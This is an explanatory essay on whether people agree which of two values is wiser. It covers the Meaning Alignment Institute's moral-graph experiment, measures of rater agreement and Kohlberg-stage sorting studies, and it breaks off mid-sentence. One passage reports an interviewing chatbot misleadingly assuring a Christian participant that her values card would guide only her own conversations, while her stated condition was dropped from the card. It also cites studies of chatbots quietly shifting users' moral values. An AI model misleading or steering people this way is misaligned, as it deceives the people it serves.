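# Whether people agree on which of two values is wiser or more mature

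## What is a person being asked when asked which value is wiser?

Companies that build AI assistants usually learn what people want by showing them two answers and asking which they prefer. A few researchers have proposed asking instead whether someone who stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another has become wiser. A value here is a standard that a person uses in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. Each person's answer is called a wiser-than judgment, and the proposal depends heavily on whether people agree in these judgments.

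In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) gave Americans a case in which a parent tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that their ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave. They asked what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replies. One value that emerged was instilling discipline, which means looking for role models, workable strategies and the sense of achievement that disciplined effort brings. Another was igniting curiosity, which means watching for moments when someone's eyes light up and for chances to guide them towards their passions.

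The researchers then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write a short first-person story linking the two. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines and felt exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading happily, without forcing it, and now puts curiosity first. Participants read the story next to the two values and said whether the narrator had become wiser.

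### Five questions about one pair

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same experiment, states explicitly that the organisers did not ask participants which value they liked more. A father who says he prefers discipline because he likes an orderly house is expressing a preference, so he would be answering a different question.

They also did not ask which value matters more. Psychologists measure importance with questionnaires about life in general, not about specific situations such as a boy refusing to do his homework. A mother can usually rank discipline above curiosity and still want the chatbot to talk about curiosity tonight. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show that what people call important can be only loosely related to what they prefer. They analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much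 seven qualities of an AI response, including factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but did not favour individual responses that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality. Length, formatting and refusal phrases, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as closely associated with the ratings.

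A judge might instead compare the reasons people give. Suppose two parents both back discipline, one because the boy will otherwise lose his computer, the other because he owes some effort to the people who teach him. They hold the same value, but one reason is more sophisticated than the other. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built his theory of moral stages on such differences. A crude reason can also support the value that most people would call wiser, as when someone favours curiosity only because it produces better marks.

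People judging which of two people is wiser consider the whole character, including experience, temper and the quality of past advice. A grandmother who believes in discipline may therefore be wiser than an uncle who favors curiosity, even if curiosity is the wiser value.

The story about astronomy calls for comparing a person with their earlier self. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. For a given person and context, one value is wiser than another if the person no longer needs the other after learning to choose by the first. That can happen because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one, or because it balances the old one against other concerns. In the homework case, both values aim at a sense of achievement, and the narrator comes to think curiosity is the better way to reach it. The researchers contrast this with moving from igniting curiosity to fostering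 a healthy family environment, which they call a shift in focus. Participants saw no gain in either direction, since the second value serves a different good.

A participant's answer can still differ from that definition in two ways. First, the question used the ordinary word "wiser", and the researchers relied on the story to suggest their technical sense, which they concede makes the intended reading more likely but does not guarantee it. Second, saying that someone "became wiser" does not by itself rank the two values. A participant could believe that a lax parent who discovers discipline has learned something, and that a strict parent who discovers curiosity has too, so the participant ranks the values only by accepting one change and rejecting its reverse.

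### Why ask about improvement at all

A language model is first trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as the raters would, and adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The comparisons do not have to be about preference. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that developers could instead rank responses by how wise raters judged the value behind each one, though they left the training itself to later work.

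In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (July 2025) make the fullest case for changing the question. Their position paper sets out a research programme for aligning AI systems, and the institutions around them, with what people value. They object that a preference ranks options without recording where the ranking came from. Someone who puts career before relationships shows the same preference whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons, which are needed to tell progress from arbitrary change. If only preferences are considered, a society that once accepted slavery and now rejects it has merely switched preferences.

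Klingefjord and colleagues want a method that can recognize when one value improves on another. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or it might be broader. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact may arrive at respect for whoever they are talking to, which explains when each should come first. Klingefjord and colleagues also argue against simply counting votes for values, because people learn over a lifetime and a popularity contest discards that learning, "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

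Recent experiments with chatbots make the worry about arbitrary change more concrete. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's value priorities before a conversation with a language model, straight afterwards, and again after a further task without AI. The conversations temporarily moved priorities towards personal concerns. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot scripted to nudge people's moral ratings in a chosen direction without telling them to change a rating. Comparing people's answers before and after would show only that the answers had changed. Asking people whether the change was an improvement is at least the right question, although those who have just been steered may be poor judges of it.

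Defenders of preferences have also proposed fixes. Some economists exclude choices that people make under addiction, and others look at what people would prefer to prefer. Edelman and colleagues answer that every such fix relies on an outside standard, because somebody has to decide which choices are distorted. That seems right, but it also applies to judgments about which value is wiser. The rater supplies the outside standard, and nobody sees what it is. If a rater calls curiosity wiser only because they dislike strict parents, they are expressing a preference.

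### How much of this data exists

The question has very little definite meaning, judging by how research on value alignment treats values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never said what they meant by values. About half (53%) treated values as static, which leaves no improvement to judge.

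The moral datasets in more recent work contain judgments of conduct, none of which are about whether a change of values was for the better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) draws on two of the largest: the Commonsense Norm Bank, with about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, and ETHICS, with more than 130,000 scenarios that test a model's grasp of justice, duty, virtue and the like. The dataset in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) pairs 1,618 dilemmas with people's verdicts, acceptable or unacceptable, and their reasons. The helpfulness scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) requires the judge to ignore wisdom, along with safety, legality and morality, so detailed help with a harmful request earns a high score.

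The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 experiment with 500 Americans is essentially the only project in the open literature that asked people directly which of two values is wiser. The institute's later work relied more on models. Its *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model from 2024, learned from synthetic conversations. The software in its *Wise AI* has a model judge instead of a person, and the model compares two responses to a moral situation instead of two values.

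Edelman and colleagues list the weaknesses of their approach as "Still mostly theoretical" and "Few existing implementations". AI companies may privately hold data on which values people judge wiser, but such judgments do not appear to be an established part of AI training in 2025 or 2026. Most of the evidence on whether people would agree has to come from studies that asked a related question, and it applies only to the extent that the two questions are similar.

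### What counts as agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It overstates how well raters agree whenever one answer is much more common than the other.

Two raters can agree on most items without reading any of the stories. If each answers "wiser" to 90% of items, at random and independently of the other, both will say "wiser" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and "not wiser" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% of items, which would look respectable in a summary.

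Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each answer, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the two random raters, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative score. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but is based on disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of raters and when answers are missing, so it suits an experiment like the institute's, where each participant saw only three stories.

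Smart and colleagues ran into the problem in their own review. Their annotators agreed 86.8% of the time on which humans' values a paper addressed, but alpha was 0.000. Average kappa between pairs of annotators on the same question was about 0.30, so two measures can differ even when both correct for chance.

A low kappa does not prove that raters were guessing. Suppose two careful raters judge 100 stories. They both say "wiser" for 90 and "not wiser" for 2, and they disagree on the other 8, so they agree on 92%. But if each said "wiser" 94 times, they would agree on about 89% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. The stories included so few clear failures that the raters had little opportunity to show they could recognise one. Smart and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa that treats the two answers as equally likely, which equals twice the agreement minus one. The careful pair would score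 0.84 on this measure, but the random pair would still score 0.64.

A better remedy is to include stories that run the other way, from curiosity to discipline, and stories in which the narrator plainly gets worse. Chance agreement then falls towards 50% for raters who pay attention, and researchers can identify anyone who approves of every change.

All these measures compare individuals. Someone who wants to train a model may care more about the average of many raters, and averages can be steady when individuals are not. Suppose each rater scores a set of value transitions from 1 to 7 for how much wiser the person became. Single-rater reliability is, roughly, the correlation to expect between the scores of two raters picked at random. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters when single-rater reliability is r:

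reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two people's scores correlate at 0.20, one person's scores account for only 4% of the variation in the other's. Yet by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average scores of 20 such people should correlate at about 0.83 (4 / 4.8) with the average scores of 20 others from the same population. A ranking of values can therefore be stable even when people disagree widely, and a paper that reports only the ranking doesn't show that disagreement.

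The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and so cancel. An error that everyone shares does not cancel, and it raises measured reliability. If one version of the astronomy story is charming enough to win over most readers whatever they think of discipline, their ratings will look like consensus about discipline. The formula also gives no information about people outside the population that supplied the raters.

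A majority can likewise appear in study after study even though individuals often disagree. Suppose 65% of a population thinks curiosity is wiser than discipline and 35% thinks it is not. Nearly every random sample of a few hundred people will have a majority for curiosity, but two people drawn at random will agree only about 55% of the time.

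## Did Americans agree when asked directly?

Participants agreed almost every time, by the organisers' count. Klingefjord and colleagues had 500 Americans judge stories about someone moving from one value to another. The Meaning Alignment Institute, in its October 2023 report on the experiment, counted 71 pairs of values with enough votes to consider and dropped only two because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. This is surprising, since the experiment was partly about abortion. How much the result means depends on who wrote the stories, how many people judged each pair, and what happened to people's opinions before the voting began.

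OpenAI funded the work through a programme on democratic ways of steering AI. The institute's full plan, called Democratic Fine-Tuning, was to gather values from the public, find out which ones people consider wiser, and train a model on the result. The 2024 paper covers the first two steps, called Moral Graph Elicitation. No participant used a model trained on the answers.

### From an opinion to a values card

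The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, the parent complains about the boy and his homework. In another, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Half the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes.

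Participants first told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer such a question with a rule or a slogan, so the researchers gave the chatbot several ways to move from that answer to what the person pays attention to when choosing. It could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value. If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone the participant admires.

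GPT-4 then wrote a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list matters most, because two people who both say they value honesty get different cards if one checks how well the evidence supports a claim and the other watches for ways a listener might misread it. The list leaves out anything that is only a means to an end, such as whether a restaurant is open when someone is choosing where to meet a close friend. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

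Five hundred separate cards would have left almost no votes for any one pair, so the researchers merged duplicates. Software searched a shared pool for similar cards, and a language model then judged whether two cards would make people pay attention to exactly the same things. When it found a match, the participant saw the existing card instead of a new one and said how well it fitted. In a later check, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well. Merging left 85 values.

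Participants next saw a selection of cards, including some that people had written for the other two messages, and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own message. They chose a card written for their own message 38.2% of the times they saw one, and a card written for another message 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But it could also mean that the cards had lost most of their connection with the question that prompted them. A card about helping someone think clearly suits a worried parent as well as a pregnant girl, and people can agree on it without agreeing about abortion.

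### How GPT-4 wrote the stories

Each participant then read three stories about a transition between values that other participants had supplied, and judged each transition. The software picked stories close in theme to the participant's own value. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* had originally proposed, in August 2023, that people judge whether someone else's value was more comprehensive than their own.

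GPT-4 wrote each story in stages. It first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a pair within a group, it had to state what both values were really about, what the person had clarified about the first value, and how each item on the first card had changed. For discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 wrote that both were about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity could drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. It then turned those answers into the story about astronomy.

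In these prompts, the researchers assumed the change was an improvement and asked GPT-4 to explain why. They didn't ask whether the person lost anything by giving up discipline. They did this deliberately, to steer participants towards the researchers' narrow sense of "wiser". They also compare the stories to deliberative democracy, where citizens hear each other's reasons before they vote. The comparison only partly fits, because those citizens usually hear the case against a proposal too.

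### When a pair of values gets an arrow

A moral graph is a network of values cards. An arrow from one card to another records agreement that the second value is wiser in a stated context, such as "when motivation is an issue". The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report lists four possible votes on a transition from one value to another: it increased wisdom, it decreased wisdom, it was a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the voter was unsure. The 2024 paper lists only three (yes, no and not sure) and describes the rule for agreement as a simple majority. The 2023 rule is stricter and has two parts.

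The organisers first checked the direction. If a substantial minority thought that the arrow should point the other way, they discarded the pair. They then checked how far the votes were spread over the four answers, using a measure called entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Here each p is the share of votes for one answer. Suppose 20 people vote, with 14 for "wiser", 2 for "less wise", 3 for "unrelated" and 1 for "unsure". The shares are 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.36 + 0.33 + 0.41 + 0.22 = 1.32 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, when all 20 people give the same answer, to a maximum of 2, when each answer gets five votes.

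Entropy would be a poor test by itself. With 14 votes for "wiser" and 6 for "less wise", it falls to 0.88 bits, although people now disagree more about the direction. The check on direction is meant to catch such pairs. With 8 votes for "wiser", 6 for "unrelated" and 6 for "unsure", nobody disputes the direction, but the entropy is 1.57 bits and fewer than half the voters chose "wiser". The report refers readers to the code for the exact cut-offs, so we can't tell from its description of the rule whether a pair at 1.32 bits gets an arrow.

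### How PageRank picks a winner

Several values in the same context may each be wiser than some other value, so the researchers needed a way to rank them. They used PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues designed to rank web pages. It gives a web page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it, and in a moral graph it gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from high-scoring values.

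In a simple version with the usual settings, each value scores 0.15 plus 85% of the score of every value that points to it. A value with several outgoing arrows divides its score among them. For example, three values might each have one arrow, to "listen patiently", which has one arrow, to "help them think it through". No arrows lead to the first three, so each scores 0.15. "Listen patiently" scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53. "Help them think it through" scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60, the highest score, even though it has only one incoming arrow and "listen patiently" has three.

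The August 2023 post defends this with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about such things, so it seems fair to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value as well. That argument is weaker for the experiment as it was run, because the people who voted on the step from Betty's value to Carla's only had to hold a value similar in theme to Betty's, not Betty's value itself. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume wiser-than judgments carry over in this way, and call for more research on it.

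PageRank also makes the result depend heavily on a few arrows. If the organisers had discarded the last arrow in the example, "listen patiently" would have come first. Typically, at most a couple of dozen voters would have decided that.

The researchers wanted this sensitivity because it lets an uncommon but better value rise. Their evidence comes from the abortion question, where they found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As votes accumulated, that value climbed to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of direct votes. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question, and it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had named the value in advance.

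### What people agreed on

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues do not explain how 100 arrows fit with the 71 candidate pairs in the earlier report. They found one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and ignored its arrows when ranking. They also report leaving out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4% of the time.

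The arrows mostly concern how to give advice. On the abortion question, participants thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They ranked helping someone explore different options above giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and helping them think critically about those viewpoints above both. Someone who considers abortion murder and someone who considers it a right can both accept these rankings. The institute says it chose a more abstract question because people agree more readily on what a chatbot should take into account than on what it should reply. The experiment found agreement about what makes good advice, but did not test for agreement about whether the girl should have an abortion.

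The institute drew the most attention for reporting many instances in which a Republican and a Democrat submitted different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. It found them by searching the data for a Republican with value A and a Democrat with value B who had each voted that value C was wiser than their own. But such pairs will turn up in any large sample where approval is common. If 70% of people approve of a typical story, a Republican and a Democrat who each read one will both approve 49% of the time, even if their votes are independent.

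A better test would compare how often Republicans and Democrats approved of the same transition, but the experiment was too small to do this well for individual pairs. Suppose ten people from each party judged a pair, and nine Republicans but six Democrats saw a gain in wisdom. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten, so a real difference between the parties could easily go unnoticed. Pooling all the pairs would give a much better estimate, but neither publication reports a pooled comparison.

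### What the 89% measures

The result that Klingefjord and colleagues feature most prominently is that 89% of participants said their value had ended up in a fair position in the final graph. This was a follow-up question, asked after participants saw their value beside two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise.

In an appendix, the same authors write instead that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. Edelman and colleagues later described the same result as 89% agreeing that both the process and the output were fair.

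The two versions of the question measure different things. A woman who submits "instilling discipline" may see that most people put curiosity above it, accept that the votes were counted properly, and still think discipline is wiser. She would say yes to the question about a fair position and no to the question about endorsement. If the main text describes the question accurately, the 89% shows acceptance of a procedure. The appendix version would be much stronger evidence of agreement about wisdom, because people would be ranking someone else's value above their own.

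About 75% of participants gained respect for the others, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Republicans endorsed the values they submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did. The Meaning Alignment Institute cautions that satisfaction will probably fall once a moral graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

Klingefjord and colleagues also compared their process with Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic had used it in 2023 to gather principles for a chatbot from the public. The researchers ran two Pol.is discussions, each with 300 Americans sampled in the same way. In one, they repeated Anthropic's question about rules for a chatbot and started with 25 of Anthropic's opening statements. In the other, they asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion,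 and started with the first 25 replies that participants in the main experiment gave the interviewing chatbot.

Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question the researchers compared, including whether participants trusted the process. But participants in the main experiment had an attentive private conversation and received a well-written account of what they care about, while Pol.is users voted on a list of strangers' remarks. The conversation alone may explain the higher scores. The comparison doesn't show that people agree more about which value is wiser than about which they prefer. To test that, the researchers could have shown everyone the same pairs of cards and asked half which value was wiser and the other half which they liked more.

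### Few votes per pair

Five hundred people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 votes, or about 21 for each of the 71 candidate pairs. If the correct number of pairs is 100, the average is 15. Either average would be lower if some votes went to pairs that didn't reach the threshold for consideration.

With so few votes, a clear majority in the sample can come from a narrow one in the population. If 16 of 20 voters call a transition a gain in wisdom, the 95% confidence interval for the population runs from roughly 58% to 92%. For 14 of 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%, so there may be no majority in the population. An individual arrow is therefore weak evidence, but chance is very unlikely to explain why 69 of 71 pairs were undisputed.

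A general willingness to say yes could have produced this result. Suppose every participant approves of any well-told story of personal growth 75% of the time, whatever the values in it. With 21 votes per pair, a majority would then see a gain in all but about one pair in 150, so the expected number of failures among 71 pairs would be less than one. The graph would appear to show broad agreement about values even though nobody had weighed them. The remaining 25% of votes would be spread over three other answers, so few pairs would have many votes for the opposite direction.

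The published figures cannot rule this out, because they describe pairs rather than people. They do not include the overall share of "wiser" votes, kappa, or how often two voters on the same story gave the same answer.

Participants seem to have rejected some transitions, including the one between curiosity and a healthy family environment. This is the paper's best evidence that voters were paying attention to the values. It would be stronger with the number of votes and a count of the other stories people rejected.

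### Would the reverse story have worked too?

The most useful test not yet done would add a reversed story for each pair. In the homework case, the narrator might jump from one interest to the next, finish nothing, and then learn from a patient music teacher that steady practice helps turn curiosity into skill. Each participant would read one of the two stories, chosen at random.

Suppose 80% of people approve of the move from discipline to curiosity. If only 20% approve of the move back, people are judging the values. If 75% approve of the move back, they are mostly judging the story, and the arrow from discipline to curiosity would have come from GPT-4's choice of which story to write.

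Klingefjord and colleagues describe no such control. In the 2023 report, the institute calls the two discarded pairs "bidirectional", so people may have judged a few pairs in both directions, but it does not compare the results. Klingefjord and colleagues call susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback of the method and write that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They propose using real transitions that people describe in their own conversations. That would remove the transitions GPT-4 invented, but people who describe how they changed usually present the change as progress.

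The institute also raised the issue when discussing much more capable AI systems, which it hopes could propose new values for people to check. One condition it sets is that an AI must not be able to produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. A reversed-story test would show whether GPT-4 could already produce such reasoning in 2023. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* gives reason to worry, since it found that even short exchanges with a chatbot can change people's moral ratings.

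The near absence of cycles is open to the same doubt. It may largely reflect which transitions GPT-4 wrote about, rather than a consistent ordering of values shared by 500 people. If GPT-4 wrote stories leading from discipline to curiosity and from curiosity to self-understanding, but none leading back to discipline, then no cycle could form among those values, however people voted.

The 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, and the graph has arrows for fewer than 3% of them. Many of the other pairs would make no sense to compare, such as a value about parenting and one about reporting on a riot. But GPT-4 selected the pairs in which one value could plausibly improve on the other, and agreement is easiest to get on those, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that people would find hard.

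### Disagreement that disappeared before the vote

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. A language model had rated this participant's first answer the most ideological on the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. She said her faith had since matured. GPT-4 then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

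She accepted it on the condition that the user was a Christian. She said that other religions are false and that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When it asked if she was satisfied, she said no. It asked again, only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the value, but the printed card does not include her condition.

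Her card went into a graph that the institute intended for a single model serving people of all political and cultural groups, so the chatbot's assurance was misleading. The assurance also removed a real disagreement from the data. She and a devout Muslim could both have ended up with "Religious Adherence" and appeared to have the same value, even though she wanted ChatGPT to treat the two of them differently.

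The card later ended up in a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The authors present this as a success because it is less ideological than her starting position, but it is also further from what she said she believed.

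The researchers defend their method by arguing that many conflicts of values are illusory, either because a person has offered a slogan instead of the value behind it or because the two values belong to different contexts. Where a conflict is real, people may still find a third value that balances the other two. If they cannot, the researchers leave the pair out. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote before the experiment that it had designed the process to filter out questions about which group should win, for example by turning "white supremacy" into a motive such as "protecting my community". It considered such filtering acceptable if most problems have a solution that suits everyone, and advised against using the process for problems that do not.

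That is a reasonable limit on what the method is for, and someone building a chatbot may well want the motive without the supremacy. But the filtering makes the later agreement much less informative. The Christian participant's refusal to encourage what she regards as a lie was more than a slogan. She held to it for its own sake, which is how the paper defines a value. The institute had listed "leading the witness" among its worries, meaning that the chatbot might give people cards that don't represent their true position, and this apparently happened in her interview.

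The researchers checked for such distortion by asking participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People overwhelmingly said yes, including those who had begun with the most ideological answers. These answers show that most people recognised themselves in their cards, but they cannot show what the cards left out, because someone can agree with every line of a card and still wish it had another.

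### No second run

Researchers should be able to settle some of these doubts without a new experiment. The institute released data about the participants and their contributions with its 2023 report, and its code repository includes an export of the moral graph. With the individual votes, a researcher could calculate the overall approval rate, agreement between voters on the same story, and approval by party. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis as of December 2026.

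Resolving other doubts would require new participants, especially from outside the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues write that it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The institute had also worried that the interview might favour fluent English speakers and people used to examining their own motives. In October 2023 it planned a larger run with participants from around the world and 100 user messages instead of three, and estimated that recruiting the participants and running the models would cost $50,000.

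The Meaning Alignment Institute then moved to artificial data. Its web page of projects, *Research Applications*, describes the next one as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open-source model. The institute raised $5,550 towards this on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for research and charity, and planned to have crowd workers assess the model. Its closing note there says that other funders covered the project and gives no results. The institute's posts up to February 2026 cover other subjects, such as the character of AI models and new kinds of market, and none of their titles announces a second round of human votes.

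In the December 2025 version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues still say it is an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

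## Do people rank moral reasons in the order that stage theory predicts?

On average, people rank at least the cruder moral reasons in the order that stage theory predicts. In 2001 three Dutch psychologists reported giving 749 students in the Netherlands and Russia several sets of nine reasons for the same action and asking them to sort each set from simplistic to wise. The average order matched Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral stages up to about the middle of the scale. The students largely agreed on which reasons were worst but agreed much less on which were best.

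The ranking task avoids two weaknesses of the Meaning Alignment Institute's experiment. Students couldn't approve of every reason, because moving one up meant moving another down, and no language model had written a story in favour of any of the reasons. But the students compared reasons for an action, not values, so the results apply only by analogy to judgments about which value is wiser.

### Six reasons about one theft

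In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the ingredients and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug, and the question is whether he should have.

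Kohlberg, in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a talk from 1971, mentions a survey in which 75% of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it. He was less interested in the answer than in the reason behind it, and he sorted reasons into six stages. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, illustrates them with reasons like these:

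| Stage | What matters | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he'll get punished. |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair deals | He should, because his wife may return the favour some day. |
| 3 | Being a good person | He should, because no husband should sit back and watch his wife die. |
| 4 | Keeping society in order | He shouldn't, because there would be chaos if everyone broke the law for a good cause. |
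| 5 | Rights that any society should protect | He should, because her right to live comes before property. |
| 6 | Principles that everyone could accept | He should, because even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife. |

Reasoning at each stage can support either action. A child at stage 1 might say that Heinz can take the drug because he asked first and it isn't a big theft, so nobody will punish him. Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the middle two conventional and the last two postconventional. He later stopped scoring stage 6 because he and other researchers had not found people who consistently reasoned that way.

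### Why a later stage should look better

Kohlberg held that people go through the stages in a fixed order and that each stage is more adequate than the one before. The first claim could be true without the second, because a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. He defended the second claim philosophically, but psychologists can also test one of its consequences. If a later stage improves on an earlier one, people who have moved from the earlier to the later should be able to tell that it is better.

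Crain uses stages 3 and 4 to illustrate why later stages are supposed to be better. Someone at stage 4 still understands that Heinz meant well, but also asks what would happen if everyone with a good motive stole. The earlier concern with motives becomes part of a wider one, which is close to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean by "wiser".

*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) describes how a person might come to see the limits of an earlier way of reasoning. It draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people develop by reflecting on their own thinking, often without noticing. A teenager who judges everything by loyalty to her friends may realise that other people are loyal to their own friends too. Loyalty then cannot settle a dispute between two groups, so she begins to think about rules for society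 as a whole. After that, an argument that appeals only to loyalty will seem incomplete to her, whichever side it supports.

Boom and colleagues expected people to put reasons in the right order up to their own stage but to have trouble ordering reasons from later stages, because people have not yet found the limits of those ways of thinking.

### Liking a reason without understanding it

James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) and Rest (1973) presented adolescents with moral arguments from different stages. According to Crain, the adolescents understood arguments below their own stage but disliked them, and preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Nisan and Koriat (1989), in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right*, add that the 1969 participants found the higher-stage arguments more convincing.

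Researchers tested whether people understood an argument by asking them to restate it in their own words. Boom and colleagues report that in several such studies, people could restate only arguments that were no more than one stage above their own.

A boy who prefers an argument he cannot restate may sense that it is better, or he may just be impressed by the wording. In 1984, Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Sandra Bichard criticised earlier researchers for leaving out some stages and for not ruling out complicated language as the reason for people's preferences. They had people compare statements from five stages, two at a time. According to Boom and colleagues, people still favoured the higher stages after Walker's team allowed for how difficult the language was.

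Rest's 1973 study, in which 47 people also ranked statements for all six stages, was less encouraging. Boom and colleagues say that this ranking gave no clear positive results, "no doubt" because the sample was small. That explanation seems unlikely, because an effect as large as the one they later found would have been easy to see with 47 people. The older statements may have been the problem, or people may find it harder to rank six reasons at once than to say which of two they prefer.

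Most of this work also does not separate liking an argument from judging it better, and a person may do either because the argument supports the action they favour.

### Sorting from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues asked participants to sort nine statements from "simplistic, LEAST SENSIBLE" to "high-minded, MOST SENSIBLE, wise", regardless of whether they agreed with the recommended action. They avoided asking which statement was most moral because the Dutch word *moreel* makes students think of old-fashioned precepts.

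Each student sorted three sets of statements: nine reasons why Heinz should not steal, nine reasons why he should, and nine reasons for keeping a promise. All the statements in a set supported the same action, so a student who wanted Heinz to save his wife could not simply put the reasons for stealing on top.

The statements came from Kohlberg's official scoring manual, which lists more than 500 typical reasons taken from interviews. The nine statements in each set represented stages 1 to 5 and the four steps in between, such as 2/3 for a reason between stages 2 and 3. The researchers kept the subject matter within each set as constant as the manual allowed, so that only the stage would vary.

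They also trimmed the statements to roughly equal length, with averages of 54 to 74 characters depending on the set, and scored each for sentence complexity. Complexity did not correlate significantly with stage. But with only nine statements, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the check could have missed a moderate tendency for higher-stage reasons to use more complex sentences.

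The participants were 553 Dutch university students in two yearly cohorts, about 80% of them women, and 196 Russian school students aged roughly 14 or 16. The researchers calculated how well each person's ranking correlated with Kohlberg's. For nine statements the formula comes down to:

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared displacements) / 120

A statement's displacement is how far, in places, a student's ranking puts it from where Kohlberg would put it. Suppose a student ranks the lowest five statements correctly and the top four in reverse order. The top four have displacements of 3, 1, 1 and 3, the squares add up to 20, and the correlation is 0.83. Reversing all nine would give a correlation of −1.

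### Agreement about the worst reasons

The averages were well above zero in every group:

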